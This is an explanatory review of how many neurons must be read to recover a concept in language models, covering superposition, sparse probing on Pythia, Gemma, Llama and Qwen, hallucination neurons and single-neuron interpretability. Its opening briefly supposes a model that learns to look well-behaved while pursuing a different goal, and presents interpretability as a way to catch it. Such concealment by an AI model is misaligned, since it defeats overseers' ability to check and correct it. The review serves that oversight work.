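# How much of a neural network must be read to recover one human concept

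## What it means to read a concept out of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure gradually adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but not what each weight comes to represent, and the finished network has no labels. Interpretability research tries to work out what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this field that studies the computations inside networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, connects it to safety because people who test only a model's behaviour may miss a model that has learned to look well-behaved while pursuing a different goal.

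Much of this work involves picking a concept, such as "this text is French", "this noun is plural" or "this answer is a lie", and trying to tell from the numbers inside the network whether it is present. That could require reading one number, a handful, or every number in a layer. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a large model for many concepts at once.

"Concept" here means a property that people recognise and can label in examples. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including those people have no words for. Unnamed concepts may well be important to how a model works, but without labels nobody can score a reading of them as right or wrong.

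### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, to which each layer of the model adds its output. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer's output cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this description. The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

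A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the stream at "bank" can pick up the "river" three words earlier. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. In symbols, if h is the stream before a layer, the standard design computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP block consists of neurons. For each token, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a single number. A second set of weights mixes the neurons' outputs back into the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. In Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, the smallest model has about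 12,000 neurons in total, and the one with 6.9 billion weights has about 524,000.

An activation is any number that the model computes while processing an input. Activations change with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Reading a concept out of a network means reading its activations.

One can read activations singly or in combination. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of activations whose value serves as a measure of a concept's strength. Geometrically, the list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and the sum measures how far the point lies along the direction set by the weights. A single neuron is the special case in which only one activation has any weight. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, though Barez and colleagues also collect counterexamples, including concepts that take up curved shapes or several dimensions.

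We have some reason to expect single neurons to carry meaning, but much less reason to expect this of single numbers in the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special axes of their space. The residual stream has no such axes, because an engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing the model's behavior.

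### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brains much earlier, and their terms are now used for artificial networks. In a local code, a concept has its own neuron. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) defines this strictly, as activity above some threshold in that neuron indicating that concept and nothing else. A neuron that fires on every French token and also on chess notation doesn't meet this definition. In a distributed code, one has to measure several or many neurons to tell whether the concept is present.

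Recovering a concept spread over several neurons requires far less reading than recovering one spread over many, so it helps to divide the distributed case. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls a code sparse when a small subset of neurons carries the concept, as three neurons in one early layer do for the phrase "social security". At the other extreme is a fully distributed code, or population code, in which the concept shows only in the activity of the whole layer.

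These terms describe how a concept relates to the neurons. A concept that involves every neuron in a layer may still be a single direction that is easy to read for someone who knows the weights.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that fires on several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. People often use the terms interchangeably, and they are related, because if a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must serve more than one. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without holding more concepts than it has neurons.

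Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a counterexample with two concepts and two neurons. Suppose at first that concept A alone drives neuron 1 and concept B alone drives neuron 2, which is a local code. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. Writing a and b for the strengths of the concepts, the neurons become

neuron 1 = 0.71a − 0.71b

neuron 2 = 0.71a + 0.71b

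Each neuron now responds to both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there are still only two concepts in two dimensions, and their directions are still at right angles, so no information is lost. Adding the two neurons' activations and multiplying by 0.71 recovers a, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 recovers b. Reading A now takes two neurons instead of one, but still only one direction.

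Concepts can also end up sharing a neuron by accident. In small models with enough neurons for each concept to have its own, random starting weights can put several concepts on the same neuron, and training can keep them there. So superposition is only one explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. In 2026, they still disagreed about how much of it superposition explains in real language models.

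### Three concepts in two dimensions

Superposition lets a network store more concepts than a layer has dimensions, even though two numbers cannot in general encode three. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the modern account of how this works. It describes very small networks trained to compress a list of artificial concepts through a layer with fewer numbers than concepts, and then to rebuild the list. A purely linear network kept as many concepts as the layer had dimensions and dropped the rest. With a ReLU at the output and concepts that were seldom active, the network kept more concepts than dimensions and arranged their directions in regular figures such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. For three concepts that are equally rare and equally important, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle.

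Let the three be French text, Python code and patent prose. Their directions are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

Python = (−0.5, 0.87)

patents = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation for a token is the sum of the arrows for the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. Reading a concept means multiplying the activation by that concept's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the products. For two arrows of length one, this sum equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1/2 at 120 degrees. The French reading is therefore the strength of French, minus half the strength of Python, minus half the strength of patents, where the last two terms are interference.

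| Present in the token | French reading | Python reading | Patent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| French and Python | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU applied to each reading sets the negative ones to zero. When French is present alone, the two false readings are negative, so the recovery is exact. When French and Python are both present, only their two readings remain, at half strength, and a cut-off of 1/4 still correctly shows whether each concept is present. When all three are present, the arrows cancel. The activation is then identical to that of a token with none of them, so no reader, however complex, can tell the two cases apart.

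How much these errors matter depends on how often they occur. Suppose each of the three concepts is present in 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Then about 2.9% of tokens carry exactly one concept, 0.03% carry two, and one in a million carries all three. In exchange for rare errors, the layer can hold an extra concept. If each concept were present in half of all tokens, one token in eight would carry all three, and the extra concept would not be worth the errors.

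Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so one other active concept disturbs a reading by less than 2%. A hundred at once, with random signs, disturb it by roughly 16%. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favourable conditions as far fewer concepts active at once than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible combinations of them.

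### Why there is no single count

The rotated pair of neurons showed that the count depends on the unit. Units also differ in how much computation it takes to read them. A direction in a stream of 4,096 numbers counts as one unit, but evaluating it generally takes all 4,096 numbers and as many weights. The same is true of a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each latent is one entry in that dictionary, and the SAE computes it from the full list of activations. In the variant that keeps only the k largest entries, determining whether a latent is active requires computing the others too. Reading a neuron seems to take less computation partly because the model has already calculated the weighted sum.

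The count also depends on the accuracy required and the kind of reader. Shi and colleagues analyze two concepts that share a single number, one pushing it to +1 and the other to −1. As the concepts become rarer, a reader with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in each, while the best linear reader recovers at most half, however rare they are. A poor score from a linear reader is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

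More generally, a simpler reader needs a wider layer. For one fixed linear map to read every combination of k active concepts to within a set error, the layer's width must grow nearly as fast as k squared. If the reader instead computes which few concepts are active separately for each input, the width only needs to grow in proportion to k, ignoring logarithmic factors, but reading each token takes more computation.

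How much of a network must be read also depends on what the reading has to establish. Researchers often begin with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a labelled concept from activations. A successful probe shows that the concept is detectable, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene, for instance by ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero or with its average and seeing what changes. Shi and colleagues set out a scale of six claims, from "some reader does better than guessing without the activations", through "changing this changes the behaviour by the claimed route", up to an account that predicts the results of interventions that were not used to fit it. The number of units that is enough for detection may not be enough for the stronger claims. For example, a single neuron may predict very well whether text is in French and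 still be only one of fifty that later layers use.

### Reading, finding and checking

It is easy to run together three different costs, so consider what each amounts to for "this text is French".

Once we know where to read a concept and which weights to use, we can measure how much of the network we must read by counting the activations needed per token. For French, that number can be as low as one, because Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in Pythia models that fire on French text and very little else.

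Learning where to read a concept takes labels, computation and labour. Labels for French are easy to get because the proceedings of the European Parliament are already sorted by language. Researchers still have to choose the comparison text carefully, because if it is all English, a neuron for accented letters will look like a neuron for French. They then have to search for the neurons. Scoring 524,000 neurons one at a time is manageable, but they form about 137 billion pairs, and no known method for finding the best set of k neurons is both fast and exact in general. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, or prove the best choice only for small k.

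Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels and produces many latents at once, but someone must still work out which latent, if any, represents French. The training can also take a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues report that training an open collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

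Checking a reading requires showing that it means the concept, that the model uses it, and that no other copy has been missed. All three are difficult for the French neuron. It also fires on French names in text that is not French, so it is unclear exactly what should count as French. It might also respond to something too rare to appear in any ordinary sample of text. Neuroscientists face the same problem. Magyar and Collins estimated that about 93% of the neurons in the human hippocampus, a region involved in memory, respond to only about one stimulus in a thousand, while experiments typically show a patient about a hundred. A neuron that responds to one of the hundred seems to represent a single person or place, but if the patient knows ten thousand people and places, it could respond to ten of them.

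To test how much a model uses a French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French text. The prediction error rose by 8% in the smallest Pythia model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-weight model, probably because the larger model carries much the same information elsewhere. Someone reading only that neuron would miss this. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a direction that increases or decreases refusal (a model declining a request), the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

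Checking a concept can easily take more computation than finding it. One audit of a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, listed in a table by Shi and colleagues, used about 84 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train dictionaries and between 500 and 650 hours to evaluate them.

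## A hundred text features in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues found the French neuron while looking for more than a hundred concepts in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. By varying how many neurons a probe could use, they measured how sparsely each model represents a concept and how that changes with size. EleutherAI had trained all seven on the same text in the same order, so differences between them should mostly reflect size.

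The concepts come in ten groups. Three describe whole documents: the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source files, and the collection a document belongs to, such as patents or Wikipedia. Three are grammatical and cover parts of speech, roles in the sentence, and properties such as tense and number. The other four cover the spelling of a token (whether it is all capitals, for example), two-word phrases with a meaning of their own, the parts of a mathematical paper, and facts about people whose names appear in the text. Each group is divided into yes-or-no questions.

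### How a k-sparse probe works

The researchers started with labelled text. For the phrase "social security", they took 2,000 short passages that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in "social" followed by another word, and 4,000 that end in "security" preceded by another word. If they had used random text as the contrast, a neuron that fires on every "security" would look like a neuron for the phrase. They then ran the passages through a model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. For properties of a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage.

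Next they ranked the neurons. The quickest way is to take each neuron's average activation on the positive examples, subtract its average on the negative ones, and keep the k neurons with the largest differences. This scores each neuron alone, so it may pick two that carry the same information. Adaptive thresholding evaluates neurons together. It fits a probe on a large set of neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, fits a new probe on the rest, and repeats. Gurnee and colleagues used it to narrow 256 neurons down to one.

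Optimal sparse probing treats the choice of k neurons as an exact optimisation problem. The solver keeps the best set it has found so far and a bound on how well any set could fit the training examples. It tightens the bound until the best set's fit reaches it, which proves that no other k neurons fit those examples better.

Whatever the ranking, the last step fits k weights and a constant, and tests the resulting probe on new text. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 test passages are French and that a probe flags 120 passages, 100 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are French, is 100/120, or 0.83. Its recall, the share of French passages that it flags, is 100/110, or 0.91. The F1 score combines them:

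F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.87

Plain accuracy would tell us less, since a probe that never flagged anything would be right 89% of the time.

To see what the limit on k does, take one layer of the model with a billion weights, which has 8,192 neurons. The number of ways to choose three is

8,192 × 8,191 × 8,190 / 6 ≈ 9 × 10^10

Naming one of 8,192 neurons takes 13 bits, because 2^13 = 8,192. Naming three takes about 36 bits, which is 39 minus the 2.6 or so saved because their order doesn't matter. At 16 bits per weight, a three-neuron probe takes about 100 bits to write down, including its constant and the bits that name its neurons. A dense probe, which can use the whole layer, doesn't need to name neurons but has 8,192 weights, so it takes about 131,000 bits. The three-neuron probe is so small that it has little room to memorise quirks of its training examples.

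If fitting and scoring one probe took a millisecond, trying every set of three neurons for one concept in one layer would take almost three years. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began by narrowing each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in average activation. They gave the exact solver only the top 50, which form 19,600 sets of three, and limited it to one minute. It often ran out of time. When it did finish, its proof of optimality covered only those 50 neurons, not the whole layer.

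The exact solver was hardly more accurate than the simple difference in averages. Averaged over models and concepts, in the best layer for each, the simple method reached an F1 of 0.832 with one neuron and 0.890 with eight, while the solver reached 0.831 and 0.902. The solver took 53 seconds and the simple method took 0.3, so once labels exist, a good small set of neurons can be found quickly. Random neurons also did better than one might expect, with 0.57 for one and 0.76 for eight. Information about a typical concept is available throughout the right layer, so a respectable score from a few neurons does not by itself show that they are special.

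### Phrases that share neurons

On the probing data, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that distinguished a phrase from similar ones almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". Its strongest activations don't reveal this. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

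The three neurons for "social security" are of this kind. Each fires on the phrase but rarely on either word alone. Each also fires on various other sequences, sometimes more strongly, but these sequences barely overlap across the three neurons. The sum of the three activations is therefore higher on "social security" than on nearly everything else in the text, which isn't true of any single neuron's activation.

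Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. In the triangle of French, Python and patents, trouble began when two concepts were present at once, and with phrases that never happens. Gurnee and colleagues work out how far one can push this. Place n mutually exclusive concepts at equal distances around a circle of radius r, in two dimensions. The reading for each concept is its product with the activation, plus a constant b, followed by a ReLU. We want it to be 1 for the concept itself and 0 for its nearest neighbour on the circle, which requires

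r² × (1 − cos(360°/n)) = 1

b = −r² × cos(360°/n)

Fitting five concepts into two dimensions without error requires r² ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ −0.4. A hundred concepts also fit without error, but they require r² ≈ 507 and b ≈ −506. Fitting more concepts takes larger weights and a more negative constant, which keeps each unit inactive until the evidence for its concept is very strong.

The Pythia models have this combination of large weights and negative constants mainly in the first quarter of their layers, where the phrase neurons are also found. This evidence is only suggestive, because the construction describes how a network could store concepts, not how neurons compute them, and something else might produce the same weights.

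Three neurons may also be an undercount. Separating "social security" from other phrases by a wide margin is useful to a model because later layers have to work with whatever noise remains, and a wide margin takes more neurons than just classifying the phrase correctly. When Gurnee and colleagues scored phrase probes on their confidence as well as their answers, the score improved as they added neurons, then leveled off. They suggest that the number of neurons at which it leveled off may be closer to the number the model really uses.

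### Neurons for French and for Go

Broad properties of a passage seemed more likely to have their own neurons, because they matter to almost every prediction and several can hold at once, so they would interfere with one another if they shared neurons. The search found such neurons for languages, programming languages and types of document, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the billion-weight model fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. It may help the model distinguish tokens that look identical but behave differently.

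Ablating one of these neurons made predictions clearly worse in its own context and barely affected other contexts. For French, ablation increased error by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, a 40-fold drop, while the number of neurons grew about 43-fold. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Besides redundancy, a possible reason is that larger models rely less on language-specific components. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) reports that activation patterns in the LLaMA-2 and BLOOM families become less tied to particular languages as the models grow.

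### What changes with size

For every concept and model, Gurnee and colleagues recorded how well the best layer did at each k from 256 down to 1. On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons for the same score, but individual concepts followed quite different patterns.

Some concepts, including many facts about people and some programming languages, gain a dedicated neuron once the model is large enough. The researchers connect this to the idea that models learn things roughly in order of usefulness, so larger models also learn less useful things. Parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed, presumably because even the smallest model had already learned them. Other concepts became less sparse. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Recovering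 the general concept then requires reading several neurons, even though the larger model has, if anything, learned it better.

Part of the average rise could also come from selection, since the best in a larger pool of neurons will tend to score higher even if no neuron has become more specialised. The largest model has 32 layers, compared with six in the smallest, and eight times as many neurons per layer.

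A few concepts could not be read well from a small number of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested one of these, falsehood, on a set of true and false statements. Small probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. The procedure began by cutting each layer to 1,024 neurons, so the signal may well be spread over more. The researchers doubt that the signal is falsehood, and think the probe picked up the model's response to an unexpected word. Sparse probes also seem to work less well outside language. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) probed a small image classifier for snakes and for a type of visual texture, and their sparse probes did much worse than dense ones.

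### Superposition or a combination of simpler concepts

A concept may not be in superposition even if one neuron gives a poor score and three give a good one. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond to a person's gender, to whether the person is alive, and to particular sports. They ask how a model would represent "living female soccer player", which three such neurons could capture together without superposition.

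Suppose the model has a separate neuron for each of three properties, being alive, being a woman and playing soccer, and each neuron outputs 1 when its property holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of the three outputs exceeds 2.5 only for living women who play soccer, so a three-neuron probe is perfect. The soccer neuron alone finds every such player, but it also flags all other soccer players. If one in ten soccer players in the data is a living woman, its precision is 0.1, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.18. The F1 score therefore rises from 0.18 to 1 as k goes from one to three, even though no two properties share a neuron.

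The F1 score for "athlete" can show the same climb for a different reason. If a model has one neuron for each of five equally common sports, each neuron has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. Together, the five neurons identify every athlete, which raises the F1 to 1.

The athlete neurons are fairly easy to distinguish from superposition because only one of the five fires for each person, whereas the three "social security" neurons fire together. That check fails for the living female soccer player, whose three neurons also fire together. Precision and recall don't help either, because each of her neurons has high recall and low precision, as did all the phrase neurons. One has to look at what else each neuron fires on. The concept is a combination if the other cases are living people, women and soccer, and it is in superposition if they are unrelated text such as "International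 Coven" and fragments of German.

This makes k a poor measure of superposition, though it is still a fair measure of how much of the network must be read. The difference matters more to someone who reads many concepts, because a monitor that already tracks gender, sport and whether a person is alive can detect the combination without reading anything more.

The names given to neurons can also be inaccurate. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations of their athlete neurons over every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything connected with a sport, and that the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

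### What a good score can hide

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, and labels rarely isolate one property. When the task is to detect politicians' names, a neuron for people in general will do well if the other examples are random text, and a neuron for anything political will do well if they are other people's names. The passages from the European Parliament are alike in style and subject, but a language could still correlate with particular topics, and the probe might then detect the topic instead of the language.

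F1 scores can easily miss rare cases. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which are so rare among all tokens that they barely affected the score.

A probe's accuracy can also come partly from the probe itself. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones. Probes can do well on these tasks too, by learning the label for each word, even though the model has no matching concept. Limiting a probe to a few neurons reduces this risk, which is one reason to prefer sparse probes, but it doesn't help with correlated labels.

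A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues had the models classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. When they ablated the neurons that best predicted the answers, the models did about as well as before. Perhaps other neurons carried the same information, or the model had computed it earlier and these neurons only responded to the result.

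Finally, a sparse probe omits duplicates by design, because if two neurons always fire together, the second adds nothing to the score. This helps when the goal is to read a concept from as few neurons as possible. But the resulting list is incomplete for someone who wants to find or remove every trace of the concept, and the score doesn't show how much is missing.

### The same test on newer and larger models

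The largest Pythia model in the search is small by current standards. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated sparse probing on three newer model families in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks on sentiment, facts, code, language, toxicity and other concepts. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

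| Model | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |

In every family, the larger model does better with the same number of neurons, which agrees with the Pythia average. The gain is modest. For Llama and Gemma, it is slightly smaller than the gain from reading four neurons instead of one. Selection may again account for some of it, especially since Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its score on the test examples. The number of layers can't be the only cause, because the two larger Qwen models both have 36.

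Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, single neurons averaged an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and sets of eight reached 0.98 or more. These scores proved misleading when they checked whether the text on which each phrase's best single neuron fired most strongly contained the phrase. It did for essentially none of the phrases, while a dictionary of learned latents passed the same test for 76% of them. The neurons carry enough information to distinguish a phrase from near misses, but no single neuron represents the phrase, much as in Pythia.

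The result was different in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate groups of neurons and uses only a few of them for any token. The strongest example contained the phrase in 20% of cases. Each layer of this model has about 92,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Results for phrases barely changed across the Pythia sizes, so this hints that phrases also get dedicated neurons when a model has enough of them. But with only one model of a different design, we can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

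The largest models in this line of work were studied for signs of hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent but false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with between 4 and 70 billion weights. They asked each model the same trivia questions ten times and kept those it always got right or always got wrong. They then fitted a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, which left between about 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000, depending on the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, that is roughly 20 neurons out of 2.3 million. A probe using those neurons identified false answers to new trivia questions with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons.

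The neuron counts don't simply track model size. Gemma 3 used about 35 neurons at 4 billion weights and 240 at 27 billion, with accuracy rising from 77% to 84%. Llama, at 8 billion weights, used only about nine but reached just 70%, and it scored below chance on questions about invented things. The counts also depend on the strength of the penalty, which Gao and colleagues tuned for each model, so they aren't minimum counts like those for Pythia.

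It is also unclear what these neurons represent. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models with 4 billion weights. Detection still worked, with an AUC of 0.81 on trivia from nine neurons of Gemma 3 and 0.97 on biomedical questions from eight, but the probe's choice of neurons was not stable. Of the 22 neurons it chose across three sets of questions, 19 had a close substitute elsewhere in the network, meaning another neuron whose activation correlated with theirs above 0.7. Refitting the probe on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron appeared in the sets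 for all three kinds of question.

Suppressing the nine trivia neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not depend on which neurons are suppressed.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026) tests the choice of neurons more strictly, comparing the selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers for each size from 4 to 256. In a Qwen model, the selected neurons did no better than the random average at any size. They did better in a Mistral model up to 64 neurons, and slightly better in a Llama model up to 128. For hallucination at least, a small set of neurons is often enough, and it need not be a particular set.

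### Counting every neuron that carries a concept

*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) counts all the neurons that can each detect a concept on their own, whereas a sparse probe looks for the smallest set that can detect it together. The study covers everyday concepts such as "cat" in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion weights. For each concept, the researchers generated 400 sentences that contain it and 1,000 about other things, then tested every neuron, including units in the attention layers, as a detector by itself. They scored each neuron by average precision, which is its precision averaged over all levels of recall. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.29, the share of sentences that contain the concept. Neurons that score above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0.5 to 0.9, count as experts.

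Larger models had more experts per concept, even as a share of all their neurons, and the difference was greatest at the strict thresholds. This is compatible with the Pythia average, in which larger models needed fewer neurons, because a model's best neuron for a concept can improve as the model grows while the number of other good ones increases. The concept can then be read from fewer neurons, even though there are more places to check for it. The tiny effect of removing one French neuron from the largest model fits this explanation.

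Some of the expert neurons for a concept are also experts for a broader one. Of the neurons in the largest model that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". Since most of the contrasting sentences had nothing to do with animals, a general animal neuron could score well on "dog". The count for a concept therefore includes neurons for related concepts, and it would be lower if more of the contrasting sentences were about those concepts. The expert sets were still fairly stable. In a pilot on GPT-2, different samples of sentences gave sets with about 80% overlap, more than Cavus and colleagues found for their small selected sets. When many neurons have similar scores, listing them all is more reliable than picking a few.

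The number of French neurons depends heavily on the cut-off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) lists 269 in Llama 3.1 with a cut-off at the top 1% and 1,786 at the top 5%. French neurons also tend to cluster in certain layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) finds 1,056 in the second layer and at most 30 per layer in 29 of the next 30. These results are consistent with the finding that a single neuron can identify French text.

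Ablation gives even larger numbers. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing the 3,000 neurons most closely tied to a concept from models with 7 and 13 billion weights, then asking the models about that concept. Removing more neurons lowered accuracy further, which suggests that the knowledge is spread over many more than 3,000. Alternatively, the 3,000 may hold facts about the concept that the questions did not cover.

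## What single neurons mean in Qwen and Llama models

Sparse probing starts from a concept and searches for neurons that carry it, but one can also start from a neuron and ask what it means. If most neurons had one recognisable meaning, someone could label every neuron in a model once and then look up concepts in the list. The list would be of little use if most neurons mixed unrelated meanings, as many interpretability researchers believed for several years. In late 2026, several researchers, including one who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mistaken.

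### The verdict of 2023

Two projects in 2023 seemed to show that few single neurons are interpretable. In one, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in the much older and smaller GPT-2, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata, who started the project, reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

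In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) similarly concluded from a one-layer transformer that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. One researcher scored neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could form no hypothesis about it. Anthropic also trained a sparse autoencoder, and its latents scored much better.

Most researchers thought single neurons respond to several concepts because of superposition. If concepts share a neuron only because they seldom occur together, knowing one of them barely helps you predict the others.

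### Two poles per neuron

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, Cammarata counted each neuron's two "poles" separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main job, often with minor variations. Around 7% do two related jobs, and the other 2–4% are still unexplained. Audits of other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of weights, gave similar results.

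A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in Qwen and Llama models can take either sign because they are slightly more complicated than a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate and a value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × value

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the value determines the sign of its activation. With a gate of 4, a value of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and a value of −2 gives about −7.9. With a gate of −4, either value gives an activation within 0.15 of zero.

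The model then multiplies the activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the model's predictions in opposite directions, since one adds a multiple of w and the other subtracts it. Different inputs can produce the two signs.

Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and those two jobs may differ. This doesn't make the neurons harder to read, because each activation comes with its sign. But the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, partly because the neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model ended in a ReLU and so had only one sign.

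Cammarata included the number because early reviewers wanted at least a rough figure, but warns against relying on it at all. In small samples of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

A neuron with one main job can respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training went on, and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step made sense given the one before. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the polysemanticity that remains in modern models.

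Recursive generalization and superposition predict different things about which concepts share a neuron. If a neuron learns to detect new things by extending from those it already detects, each should be close to at least one other, and these links should be visible as they form during training. Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron need not be linked.

The distinction matters a great deal for understanding the network, but less for reading a concept. A monitor that used the "iy" neuron to detect those letters would raise false alarms on "do it yourself", even if the neuron came to respond to both for a sensible reason. It would need a second neuron, or some other information, to tell the two apart.

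Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car neuron fed into several neurons in the next layer that responded mainly to dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination, and regards the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition. This is a strong objection to that example, since storing a concept this way is pointless if no later neuron recovers it. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

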